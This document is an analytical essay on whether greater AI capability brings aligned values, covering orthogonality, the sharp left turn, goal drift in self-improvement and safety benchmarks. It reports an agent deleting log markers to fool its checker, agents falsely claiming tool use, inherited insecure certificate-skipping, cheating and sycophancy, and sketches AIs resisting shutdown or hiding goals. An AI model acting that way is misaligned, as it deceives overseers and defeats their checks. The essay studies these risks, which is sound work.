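2. A sufficiently intelligent AI would discover them.
3. Knowing them would give the AI a motive to follow them.
4. This motive would be stronger than the AI's other goals.
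5. Following them would be good for people.

Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis by drawing on the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot make anyone act without a desire. If Hume was right, the paperclip AI could be certain that killing is wrong and kill people anyway, because it has no desire to avoid doing wrong. Immanuel Kant usually represents the opposite view, that a fully rational being would be moral. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*, a summary of Chalmers' paper, discusses the choice between these views.

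But Bostrom's thesis does not depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an AI might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Or it might work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but he points out that the man could still be excellent at planning, for example by efficiently booking all his dental work for Tuesdays. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean this sort of skill, so an AI could have a great deal of it and still lack whatever else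 a person needs to appreciate moral truths.

Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's versions of orthogonality are easy to confuse. Yudkowsky once gave the economist Bryan Caplan a summary of the thesis that included the claim "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right has some motive to do it. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, and assumed that the rest of the summary meant roughly the same thing. But someone can accept moral internalism and still agree with Bostrom, since the motive might be weak or the AI might never make the judgement.

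Some moral realists, who believe in moral truths, object that Bostrom gets this result by defining intelligence too narrowly. They say he separates skill at planning from the rest of reason, whereas a real AI might acquire the two together. They think an AI that could reason well about everything except ethics would be as strange as one that could reason well about everything except black holes. They also point out that evolution shaped humans to reproduce, yet humans used their general ability to reason to reach moral conclusions that have nothing to do with reproduction.

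This is a fairly good argument that a superintelligence would *discover* any moral truths that exist, but a much weaker one that it would follow them. If the paperclip AI has false beliefs about black holes, some of its predictions will be wrong and some of its plans may fail, which gives it a reason to correct those beliefs. If it knows that suffering is bad but doesn't care, its predictions are just as accurate and it makes just as many paperclips, so it has no similar reason to start caring.

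The human example is also ambiguous, because people who came to care about strangers or animals already had some sympathy to build on. In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, which Carlsmith discusses in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, humans meet aliens who eat their own children. The aliens approve of this on reflection, and they kept doing it after they became able to change it. A story can't show how real minds would develop, but this one illustrates a possibility that a moral realist has to rule out, which is that a species could start with different values, reason as well as we do, and still end up with values unlike ours.

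An AI might even deliberately avoid moral knowledge. Suppose the paperclip AI expected that studying ethics would make it care about people. By Omohundro's argument about protecting goals, it would then have a reason not to study ethics too closely. It might not see the danger in time, though, since it would need to know a lot about human morality to predict what humans will do. Still, moral convergence is most plausible for an AI that already wants to do what is right or has no settled goals yet.

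A morally perfect AI might not be friendly. If pleasure were the only thing of value, it might be right to replace people with machines that could feel more of it. So someone who trusts a superintelligence to follow the moral truth has to accept whatever that truth requires.

Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which minds are possible. It rules out any guarantee that intelligence brings good values, but intelligent systems might still have good values more often than not.

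### Could a superintelligence misread its instructions?

Suppose people tell an AI to maximise human happiness, and it decides to put everybody on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that such stories are incoherent. Most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this plan, so he finds it odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

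Hibbard had made a similar objection to Yudkowsky's example of an AI that fills space with tiny smiley faces, arguing that the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one. Loosemore suggests that the AI could have checking code that compares its plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had already considered this and worried that the AI might rewire the programmers' brains to make them approve. Loosemore replies that an AI required to ask before it acts would also have to ask before rewiring anyone.

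He thinks the stories come from imagining AI as a logic engine that treats its conclusions as beyond question. A real superintelligence would know that many of its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it often has to stop searching for better answers before it has considered everything. If its programmers were horrified by the dopamine plan, it should suspect that its reasoning had gone wrong.

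Loosemore prefers a design called swarm relaxation, in which a large number of simple elements adjust to one another until together they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. This spreads the AI's values across the whole system, so a mistake in one line of code can't ruin them. He notes that about seven billion people are general intelligences of this kind, while none of the logical kind exist. He predicts that even a badly designed logical AI would notice the contradiction between being certain and knowing it is fallible. It would then rebuild itself as a swarm and put the checking code somewhere secure. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a version of the essay on LessWrong, he says more cautiously that the AI would make itself "(probably) safer". If he is right, an AI that can improve itself will also fix its own unfriendliness.

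A reader of the LessWrong version answered that the dopamine drip and the smiley faces are only examples. Designers can guard against any one of them, but they can't foresee every failure.

A bigger problem is that an AI can doubt its conclusions without doubting its goal. The nanny may wonder whether the drip will produce the brain state that its code defines as happiness, and, separately, whether that brain state is what the programmers had in mind. Their horror is excellent evidence about what they had in mind, but almost no evidence about whether the drip will work. An AI that picks the action a with the highest E[U | a] can use what it learns about people to improve its predictions. That knowledge doesn't change U, and it will affect the AI's choices in the way Loosemore hopes only if U already gives some weight to what the programmers meant.

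Programmers can try to build an AI like that. Yudkowsky's 2001 design was one attempt, and an AI built that way would respond to its programmers' protests much as Loosemore expects. It would also try to keep its checking code when it redesigned itself. But its programmers would have given it this concern, and an AI without the concern might delete the checking code because it gets in the way. The swarm design doesn't solve this either, because some of the seven billion people Loosemore cites as examples understand what others want and defraud them anyway.

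Even if the programmers tell an early version of the AI to make itself friendly as soon as it understands what friendliness is, they still have to give it a provisional way to recognise friendliness. Neither they nor the AI fully understand friendliness at that stage, so this description may be slightly wrong, and the AI may then rebuild itself to match it. A superintelligence could tell the programmers what they should have written, but they have to write something and build the AI before they can ask. By then it may know about their mistake and not want to correct it.

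This problem looked harder when Loosemore was writing, because no AI could understand ordinary instructions. To tell an AI to do what they meant, programmers would first have had to make it understand meaning, which might have been as difficult as specifying human values directly. Language models now understand most everyday requests without being superintelligent, so people can explain what they want to a system that isn't yet powerful enough to resist correction. They still have to make sure it acts on the explanation.

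### Doing a good job and doing what people want

The success of language models has made another argument more attractive. On a common definition, an AI is aligned if it does what its user intends, and users intend their systems to be good at things. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of chess. People want a chess program to win, so one that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned.

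In chess, the overlap between capability and alignment is little more than a matter of definition, but it is more interesting in open-ended work. If a manager asks an assistant to tidy up a report before a meeting, a good assistant corrects the spelling and leaves the disappointing sales figures alone, even though the manager never mentioned them. An AI that changes the figures to make them look tidier is bad at the job as well as misaligned. As tasks become longer and vaguer, doing them well depends more on working out what people want. On this view, a sufficiently capable AI would have to be aligned, because otherwise it couldn't do the work.

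But it only has to *understand* what people want. A con artist may understand a victim better than the victim's friends do, and use that understanding to carry out the fraud. An assistant that understood the manager perfectly could do excellent work for years to gain more responsibility, then use that responsibility for something else.

A defender of the argument might answer that training can shape what an AI wants as well as what it understands. If people reward an AI only when it does what they want, it may well come to want the same things. In an online discussion of an essay on alignment, a user called GavCo made a similar claim. He distinguished the ability to deceive, which an AI needs for some games and business negotiations, from deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to be aligned during training. If a company trains a model to have a consistent character based on human values,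 GavCo saw no plausible reason why the training would lead the model to fake that character.

Another user, godelski, replied that training already rewards deception. Nobody has an objective measure of truth or good writing, so people reward the answers that look right to them and can't penalise errors they don't notice. He compared this to marking a mathematics test by looking only at the final answers, even though a student may have made two mistakes that cancel out or cheated.

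A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an AI doesn't know an answer. If it admits this, it gets 0. If it bluffs, it gets 1 when the bluff succeeds and −1 when someone catches it. With d as the chance of being caught, bluffing earns on average

(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−1) = 1 − 2d

Training therefore favours bluffing whenever people catch fewer than half the bluffs. If they catch 60% of an AI's bluffs, it does better by being honest. But if a more capable successor bluffs so well that they catch only 40%, the same training encourages it to bluff. The successor behaves worse because it is more capable, even though it understands exactly what people want.

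This undermines the idea that doing well in training is the same as being aligned, since the two match only as far as people can judge the work. It doesn't refute GavCo's narrower claim, because an AI could learn to bluff about difficult questions without having a secret long-term plan.

### Soares and the sharp left turn

Nate Soares, who worked with Fallenstein on Vingean reflection, thinks the gap between an AI's capabilities and its alignment will grow suddenly. He expects the AI to become good at subjects far outside its training, such as biotechnology, but he doesn't expect the good behaviour it learned in training to carry over. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

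His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors according to inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well they passed on their genes, including through relatives. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it, and both usually increased their fitness. When humans became intelligent enough to understand genes, they did not start to care about spreading them, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing. Meanwhile their abilities had grown far beyond anything evolution selected for, enough to build rockets and land on the moon.

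Soares argues that a developing mind tends towards general ability in a way that it does not tend towards good values. An AI can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking and planning from many different tasks, because one underlying logic makes those lessons useful everywhere. But the lessons are equally useful for any objective, and nothing comparable moves the AI towards the objective its makers had in mind. Similarly, an AI that edits itself can use a small improvement in its programming ability to become better still, but if its values are half right, it has no obvious reason to edit them towards ours rather than away from them.

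Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in many video games and simulated worlds. It learns to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company decides that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes much better at reasoning in general. It realises that being shut down would prevent it from achieving almost anything, and this reason to avoid shutdown now outweighs its trained habit of allowing it. Recursive self-improvement is one way an AI could reach this point, but Soares's argument isn't specific to it. Humans overtook other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

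An obvious objection is that evolution never selected for the values in question. It selected for behaviour that happened to spread genes, and no early human could have wanted to spread genes as such, because none had the concept. Humans therefore didn't lose the goal of genetic fitness when they became intelligent, because they never had it. AI developers can train more directly for the goal they want. A language model already has concepts such as honesty and consent, and developers can reward it for reasoning about them, look for bad results, and change the training. Soares accepts that people have a better chance than natural selection because they can foresee problems, but he doesn't think current proposals use this advantage well enough.

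The objection weakens the analogy considerably, but it doesn't show that the training works. A model can have the concept of honesty, reason about it correctly and still aim for approval. Soares makes a similar point about animals. Chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that doesn't suggest that a chimpanzee made more intelligent would be more willing to give up its hunger and eat only for the sake of its genes. He therefore considers a model's correct answers to moral questions little evidence either way.

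This makes his view difficult to test. He expects AIs to improve on many measures of alignment before the turn, so good results before then wouldn't count against his prediction. He admits that sceptics may have little reason to change their minds until it is too late. He would reconsider if researchers gained a technical understanding of intelligence that contradicted his model, or perhaps if AIs passed certain levels of capability without a sharp turn, though he can't yet say exactly which levels.

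Soares's conclusion also depends on how precisely people need to get an AI's values right. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues for a less demanding target, an AI that follows instructions safely and whose most important motive is to reject any opportunity to go rogue. Such an AI could have rather strange values in other respects without causing a disaster. This helps if the AI keeps rejecting these opportunities as it becomes more capable, which Soares doubts.

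### Do more capable models behave better?

The best test would compare many models that differ in intelligence but were otherwise trained the same way. Comparisons between commercial models are harder to interpret because each new model is usually built with more computing power and different safety training.

In 2025, Anthropic tested its own models and those of its rival OpenAI in simulated situations with some external safeguards switched off. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem before answering, were at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's models. OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved more worryingly, especially by helping with misuse. This fits the idea that better reasoning improves behaviour, but the models also differed in training. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, telling users what they wanted to hear.

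*Alignment will happen by default*, an opinion piece from November 2025, argues that as developers have applied more and more reinforcement learning and produced more intelligent models, the models have simply become better at following their developers' intentions. It adds that prompting a model to be dishonest or evil is very difficult, and that someone who wants this has to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). This last point partly supports Bostrom, because if further training can make a model dishonest while leaving it capable, its intelligence was not what kept it honest.

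Cheating also does not seem to have disappeared as models have improved. A commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* recalled tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 5.6 all cheated at high rates on cybersecurity tasks. The commenter thought the OpenAI models cheated about 1.5 to 2 times as often as Mythos Preview, but gave these figures from memory, so they may be only roughly right.

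*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives a reason not to read too much into models' good behaviour so far. In early 2024, its author had listed three ways a model might acquire bad goals. First, making models larger might be enough, even if they only learn to predict text. The author gave this a 5–10% chance of becoming a catastrophic problem. Second, reinforcement learning might accidentally favour a misaligned character among the many that a model can imitate, with a 10–15% chance of catastrophe. Third, rewarding models for getting results in the world over long periods might favour AIs that seek power to get them. Two years later, the author thought that AI developers had not yet encountered the problems expected to make alignment hard. If so, both optimists and pessimists would expect today's models to behave fairly well, and would disagree mainly about what happens after much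 more training on long tasks.

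## Can self-improvement go ahead while friendliness is unsolved?

If greater intelligence doesn't reliably bring good values, an AI might keep improving itself while nobody knows how to make it friendly. In 2004 Yudkowsky listed four ways this could happen. Other writers have since argued that goal stability can wait, or that rapid improvement doesn't need a self-improving agent. Researchers have built programs that rewrite their own code, and AI companies now use their models for part of their research.

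### Letting the AI solve goal stability

An AI could become very capable even if nobody had first worked out how to keep its goals stable. Suppose the paperclip AI doesn't know how to preserve its goals, so that version 4's goal is to make staples and version 7's is to find large prime numbers. Omohundro argues that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to improve itself, so the AI keeps doing so. Eventually one version is intelligent enough to work out how to preserve goals. That version or a later one can then preserve its own goals, if it wants to, before another rewrite changes them.

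Suppose that from this point on, each rewrite has a 10% chance of producing a version that secures its goals. After 50 rewrites, the chance that some version has done so is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

If only one in a thousand of the goals an AI might lock in would be good for people, the chance that it locks in a good one never rises above one in a thousand, however many times it rewrites itself. Giving the AI good goals at the start helps only if they survive until it can protect them. With a 5% chance of losing them at each of the first 30 rewrites, they would survive all 30 about 21% of the time.

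Delegation therefore works only for someone who wants a powerful AI and doesn't care what it pursues. People who do care have no obvious way to choose the goals the AI will have when it learns to preserve them.

The argument assumes that the AI keeps getting better while its goals change. A version that wanted to do nothing, or to delete itself, would end the series. A version that foresaw the loss of its goals and refused to continue, as Salib expects, would also end it, provided that nobody else controlled the rewriting. But a reckless developer could restart from a backup whenever a series failed, and would need only one series to succeed. If so, an AI can improve for a long time without stable goals.

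### Does a good AI need help to stay good?

People could also deliberately delegate goal stability, by building an AI that already has good goals and letting it work out how to keep them. Paul Christiano defends this idea in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, a post on the website Arbital. He thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) was focusing mainly on stable self-improvement, and he doubted that the problem was especially important for safety.

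Christiano imagines an AI, A, that shares its makers' utility function, U, and estimates everything as well as they do. To decide whether to build another AI, B, A needs to estimate how much U to expect if B exists, which Christiano treats as an ordinary question of fact. If B also maximises U, A should see that B's existence will tend to be good. If B has some other goal, A should be about as likely as a person to notice. He concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that otherwise they can safely leave it to a human-level AI.

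On this view, A doesn't need the general trust in its own logic that Löb's theorem rules out. It can treat its own judgements like those of a wise colleague, as evidence that can be outweighed. People trust their own judgement in much the same way, because it has usually served them well rather than because of an axiom.

Christiano considers the worry that if designers left out some valid pattern of reasoning, the AI would regard it as a mistake and build successors that also rejected it. He replies that an AI that wants to predict accurately will adopt whatever patterns of reasoning lead to accurate predictions, much as it would adopt a law of physics.

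A more practical worry is that a long series of successors requires extreme reliability. A careful AI might have to move slowly and fall behind competitors that let their systems' values change. Christiano answers that an AI with human-level abilities can do the reliability engineering as well as people can, and he suspects that people gain little by starting early, partly because the series may be short. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, or almost 14, and by then the AI will have made its earlier design work obsolete. He estimates that saving up small changes until they amount to 30% would slow progress by less than a quarter.

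This allows a much higher risk per rewrite than the earlier calculation for a billion rewrites. A goal has a 99% chance of surviving ten rewrites if the risk of losing it at each one is about one in a thousand.

Christiano also thinks the most dangerous kind of bug is rare, because it would have to change the AI's goals while leaving its behaviour almost exactly as intended, so that nobody noticed. Ordinary testing should catch most other faults, and the old version can monitor the new one. He adds that improbable bugs cause the most trouble in computer security, where attackers search for them, and that AI design generally has no such adversary.

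The argument makes a good case that an AI with the right values would try to pass them on sensibly. But it assumes an AI that already shares people's values, so it doesn't address the problem of goal content. It also gives people no reason to trust an AI whose values are only roughly right, because such an AI would use the same good judgement to preserve its errors. And an AI that is only as good as people at judging successors may make the same mistakes they do.

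### Many services and no self

The paperclip AI and Christiano's A are both single agents that choose their own successors. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that recursive improvement doesn't need an agent of this kind. AI research consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as designing chips, writing training algorithms and building benchmarks, and none requires competence at everything. Developers can automate the jobs one at a time with specialised systems, and better systems for one job help with the rest. Progress could become extremely fast without any system improving itself.

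In a paperclip factory run this way, one service designs planning programs, another trains them, and a third tests them. The factory installs a planner that passes the tests. That planner schedules wire deliveries and never rewrites anything. When a better planner arrives, the factory replaces the old one without asking for its approval.

Companies already separate learning from doing in this way. Drexler points to self-driving cars, whose manufacturer collects data from the whole fleet, trains an improved system centrally, tests it, and sends every car a copy. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one, so a car that learned only from its own experience couldn't compete.

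Drexler thinks developers would also have little reason to build a self-improving agent. An AI would have to be good at improving AI before it became good enough at everything else to threaten the world. At that stage, its developers could instead use the same abilities in an open research process, testing each part separately, limiting the information it receives, and having rival systems criticise its work. Staying involved might not slow them down much. Basic research on algorithms doesn't directly affect the world, so it needs few human decisions. Applications need more guidance, but finding out what people want is part of making a useful product.

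If Drexler is right, much of the problem of keeping goals stable disappears. No agent has to keep the same goal through thousands of rewrites, prove that its successor is trustworthy, or decide whether improvement is worth the risk. The services may still need goals, but each can have a limited task that ends, and people can replace a service that does its task badly.

Drexler's proposal doesn't make the services friendly, though. Someone still has to decide what they are for and check that they do it. He warns that advanced services could help people do deliberate harm, or make products that are pleasant and addictive. Several connected services might also start to behave like a single agent that nobody intended to build.

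He concedes, too, that services able to build any kind of AI could build a dangerous self-modifying agent. He expects somebody to build general-purpose agents of this sort unless others prevent it, because so many people want to. He hopes that by then the world will have powerful AI services to defend itself with. For this to work, the defences have to exist before the agents do.

Researchers are already building agents that change themselves, although friendliness is unsolved. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several, including one that edits its own code while running. These systems are far weaker than the agents Drexler had in mind, but they show that some people will build self-modifying agents even when they have other ways to improve AI.

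### Tests in place of proofs

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduced the best-known example, a system of the same name. Unlike Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine, it needs no proof before it rewrites itself. It makes the change, then measures the result on a benchmark.

The system begins with one coding agent, a language model with tools for reading and editing files. Each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies records of its past performance, proposes a change to its own code, and makes it. The modified agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

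Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, but lower-scoring agents can too. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* explains that this produces a growing tree of agents that can explore several paths at once. A method that kept only the current best agent would discard changes that lower the score, even though some of them may lead to much better ones.

The first agent solved 20% of the tasks in a test based on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents improved the code around the language model, for example by giving it better editing tools. The model's parameters, the benchmark and the method of choosing parents stayed fixed.

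The design relies on the assumption that an agent better at programming will also be better at reprogramming itself. Chalmers's induction depends on a similar condition. This may not always hold, because an agent with a high score could have descendants that perform poorly. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore scores an agent partly by how well its whole line of descendants performs.

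The tests also gave the agents an opportunity to cheat. Some agents claimed to have run tools that they had not run. The researchers asked the system to fix this and scored the agents with a program that used markers in their logs to look for false claims. One agent earned a perfect score without solving the problem. It removed the markers, which its instructions told it to leave alone, so the program could no longer find any false claims.

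This is a problem for Christiano's view that AI design has no adversary. A process that rewards high scores will also reward a program that defeats the checker, even if nobody set out to defeat it. The researchers did discover this by inspecting the agent's changes, which supports his other point about watching successors. Inspection will be harder when the successor writes code that its inspectors can't follow.

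A flaw can also last for many generations without anything trying to preserve it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent performs tasks and a second agent can rewrite both the first agent and its own improvement procedure. The researchers added tasks to the system's benchmark that used self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects because anyone can make one. The second agent then added a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

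Unlike the paperclip AI, which keeps its goal deliberately, these agents kept a bad habit, probably because it lowered their scores on the new tests too little for the selection process to remove it. Selection by benchmark can preserve only the good qualities that the benchmark measures, and it can also leave bad ones in place.

### An index of goal drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried in *SAHOO* to measure drift directly and to stop self-improvement when the drift went too far. They gave Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. The model answered each task and then revised its answer for up to 20 cycles, using feedback on its quality and on any rules it had broken.

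After each cycle, Sahoo and colleagues compared the new answer with the first one and calculated a Goal Drift Index:

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Each term measures how much the answers have changed in one respect. "Distribution" compares the overall pattern of recent answers with the original pattern, and "structure" covers features such as length and the use of lists. The researchers chose the weights using 18 practice tasks on which people had labelled cases of substantial drift. If the index rose above 0.44, the process stopped.

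| Type of task | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average GDI | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Average drift stayed below the limit and mostly levelled off after three to five cycles. Programming and mathematics improved by 17–18%, but truthfulness improved by less than 4% and accounted for all the broken rules. In 91 of the 170 cases the model made something up, and in another 48 it was overconfident. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that making an answer more fluent can make it less accurate. If so, improvement is easiest where a computer can check the answer, and riskier where the standard is harder to state.

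However, the index measures changes in answers, and answers may change a lot while goals stay the same. Turning a paragraph into a list could add as much as 0.21 to the index even if the advice were identical. Changing "do not mix these chemicals" to "mix these chemicals" removes only two words and might barely change the index. An AI whose only goal was already to make paperclips would score well as long as its answers kept sounding the same. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reveal a goal that was wrong from the start, and that a deceptive system might evade it.

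The experiment is also a long way from recursive self-improvement. The model revised its answers in response to prompts, but it did not produce a better model for the next task. The researchers had no comparison group that revised its answers without the safeguards, so the results don't show how much the safeguards helped. The paper also gives contradictory figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer within the limit, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. It is a useful attempt to measure drift, but weak evidence that a self-improving AI would keep its goals.

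### Fifteen edits are not a billion

Pu and colleagues use a stricter definition of recursive self-improvement, under which an agent must change the method by which it revises its own learning rules, and then use the new method in later rounds. Their example is a coding agent that keeps submitting untested programs. If the agent adds an instruction to run tests first, it improves its work but not the way it learns. If it instead changes the rule that selects its training examples, so that it sees more cases where somebody forgot to test, it changes how it learns, but it still revises such rules by the same method as before.

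Few experiments have followed such a process for long. In their October 2026 survey, Pu and colleagues list one system that made 15 edits to itself, another that completed two cycles of training, and a Hyperagents experiment that ran 100 rounds of search. Edits, training cycles and search rounds are different kinds of change, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but all three runs are short compared with the series of rewrites the early theorists imagined.

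Even 15 edits without harm would be weak evidence that a longer series is safe. An AI with an 18% chance of losing some good quality at each edit would still get through 15 edits unharmed about 5% of the time, so a clean run can't firmly exclude a risk that high. Likewise, a clean run of 100 edits couldn't firmly exclude a risk of about 3% per edit, and at that rate the quality would almost certainly be gone after a thousand edits. If Christiano is right that ten large improvements would be enough, short experiments are more informative, provided their edits are large too.

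It is also hard to tell whether a system has become better at improving itself. The system that made 15 edits initially solved 17% of a set of 50 programming problems and reached 53% at its peak. But the researchers didn't run a version in which an unchanged agent proposed all the edits, so some of the gain may have come from having more attempts. The Hyperagents researchers did run such a comparison. Pu and colleagues report that the advantage of self-modifying agents over simple search can disappear when both receive the same feedback and computing budget.

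Another experiment in the survey let a system's skills and the program that graded them evolve together. After the researchers removed the fixed reference points from the grading, a measure of report quality passed almost everything, while a separate measure of skill improved. The system was therefore getting better at something while losing the ability to tell good reports from bad ones. People who expect self-improvement to advance faster than friendliness worry about this combination.

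Pu and colleagues found that studies of reusable improvement methods had focused on gains in capability, and that far fewer had checked whether the systems still obeyed their behavioural rules and responded to human correction. They consider it an open question whether good behaviour would last if language models revised their own methods of improvement many times. They want researchers to start with two identical systems, let one revise its method while the other's stays fixed, and test both over several generations against standards that neither can edit.

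### AI companies and their own models

Companies are running the largest experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so an outside assessment might give a different figure.

Even if Claude does lead 26% of the work, we can't work out from that share how much faster progress is. Suppose Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the remaining 74% at their old speed. The whole job would take 74% as long, so progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. The real effect could be larger if Claude does research that nobody would otherwise have attempted, or smaller if people spend a lot of time checking the results.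 In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace.

Cunningham and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, judged that the feedback loops in AI development were not yet self-sustaining. Such loops can still speed up progress. If a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 5%, which leads to 2.5%, and so on, the gains add up to 20%, and people have to supply the next improvement. If each gain led to another at least as large, the process could continue without them.

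Partial self-improvement is already under way. Companies began it without waiting for a solution to alignment, though some have paused training after safety incidents. This is good evidence that AI can contribute to its own improvement before people solve friendliness. The process also resembles Drexler's picture more than Omohundro's, since people still set the direction and decide whether to release each new model.

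AI improvement under human supervision is much weaker evidence about an AI that improves itself alone. When people inspect each successor and can retrain or reject it, the AI doesn't have to preserve its own goals. Nobody has run a long series in which each AI designs, trains and approves the next without human help, so nobody knows whether the AIs' goals would drift, settle or stop the improvement.

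## Do alignment and capability come apart in today's models?

AI companies have made their models far more capable without solving alignment, so researchers can now check whether alignment has kept up. To do this, they have to tell alignment and capability apart. In *What is the alignment problem?*, Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, calls a system capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. So when a system fails, he asks whether it could have succeeded.

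However many times a system fails at a task, it may still be able to do it, and one success that isn't a lucky guess proves that it can. Suppose a customer asks an airline's chatbot whether she can get a refund, and it gives a vague answer. She then tells it that she works for the airline, repeats the question word for word, and gets the exact rule. The chatbot could have given the rule the first time, so its first answer was a failure of alignment. But if nothing she tries produces the rule, she can't tell whether the chatbot lacks it or the airline has configured it not to discuss refunds.

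A reader of Leike's post added that a chatbot which stays quiet because the airline told it to may be perfectly aligned with the airline, so anyone who uses the test has to decide whose intentions count.

### Training a model on what people prefer

In 2022 OpenAI published the best-known case of alignment training that also made a model more useful. Its language model GPT-3 had only learned to predict text, so it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. To make InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers collected examples of good answers and asked people to rank other answers. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and the researchers trained the language model to give answers that the second model rated highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3,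 which had 175 billion.

Much of this was a gain in alignment by Leike's test. The smaller model probably knew less than GPT-3, so GPT-3 must often have been able to give better answers than the ones it gave. But users also got a model that could do more for them. Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024) gives RLHF as an example of alignment work that advanced capability, because it made language models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks coherently.

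The 2022 result came from comparing a model trained on people's preferences with one that wasn't. RLHF has since become a standard part of building chatbots, so people's preferences between them probably now depend largely on the chatbots' knowledge and skill.

### Safety tests that measure capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how closely scores on safety benchmarks track general capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

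They first combined each model's results on 12 benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score. They chose the weighted sum that varied most from model to model. For chat models, it accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

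ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. A ρ of 1 means the rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. In this table, a negative number means more capable models tended to do worse.

| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
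|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
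| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with it at least as strongly as capability benchmarks did with one another, which was 0.68 on average.

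The benchmarks at the top mostly test what a model knows or how good its answers are, while several of those lower down test how it behaves. Ren and colleagues draw this distinction tentatively for the ethics benchmarks, and warn against relying on it without measurements. The distinction fits the earlier point that an AI can understand what people want without having the same goals. However, the correlations don't establish a cause, and the more capable models may also have had more safety training.

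A measure can also track capability because of how researchers calculate it. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, which is useful for safety because people then know when to rely on it. One common measure, the Brier score, can be split into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement term

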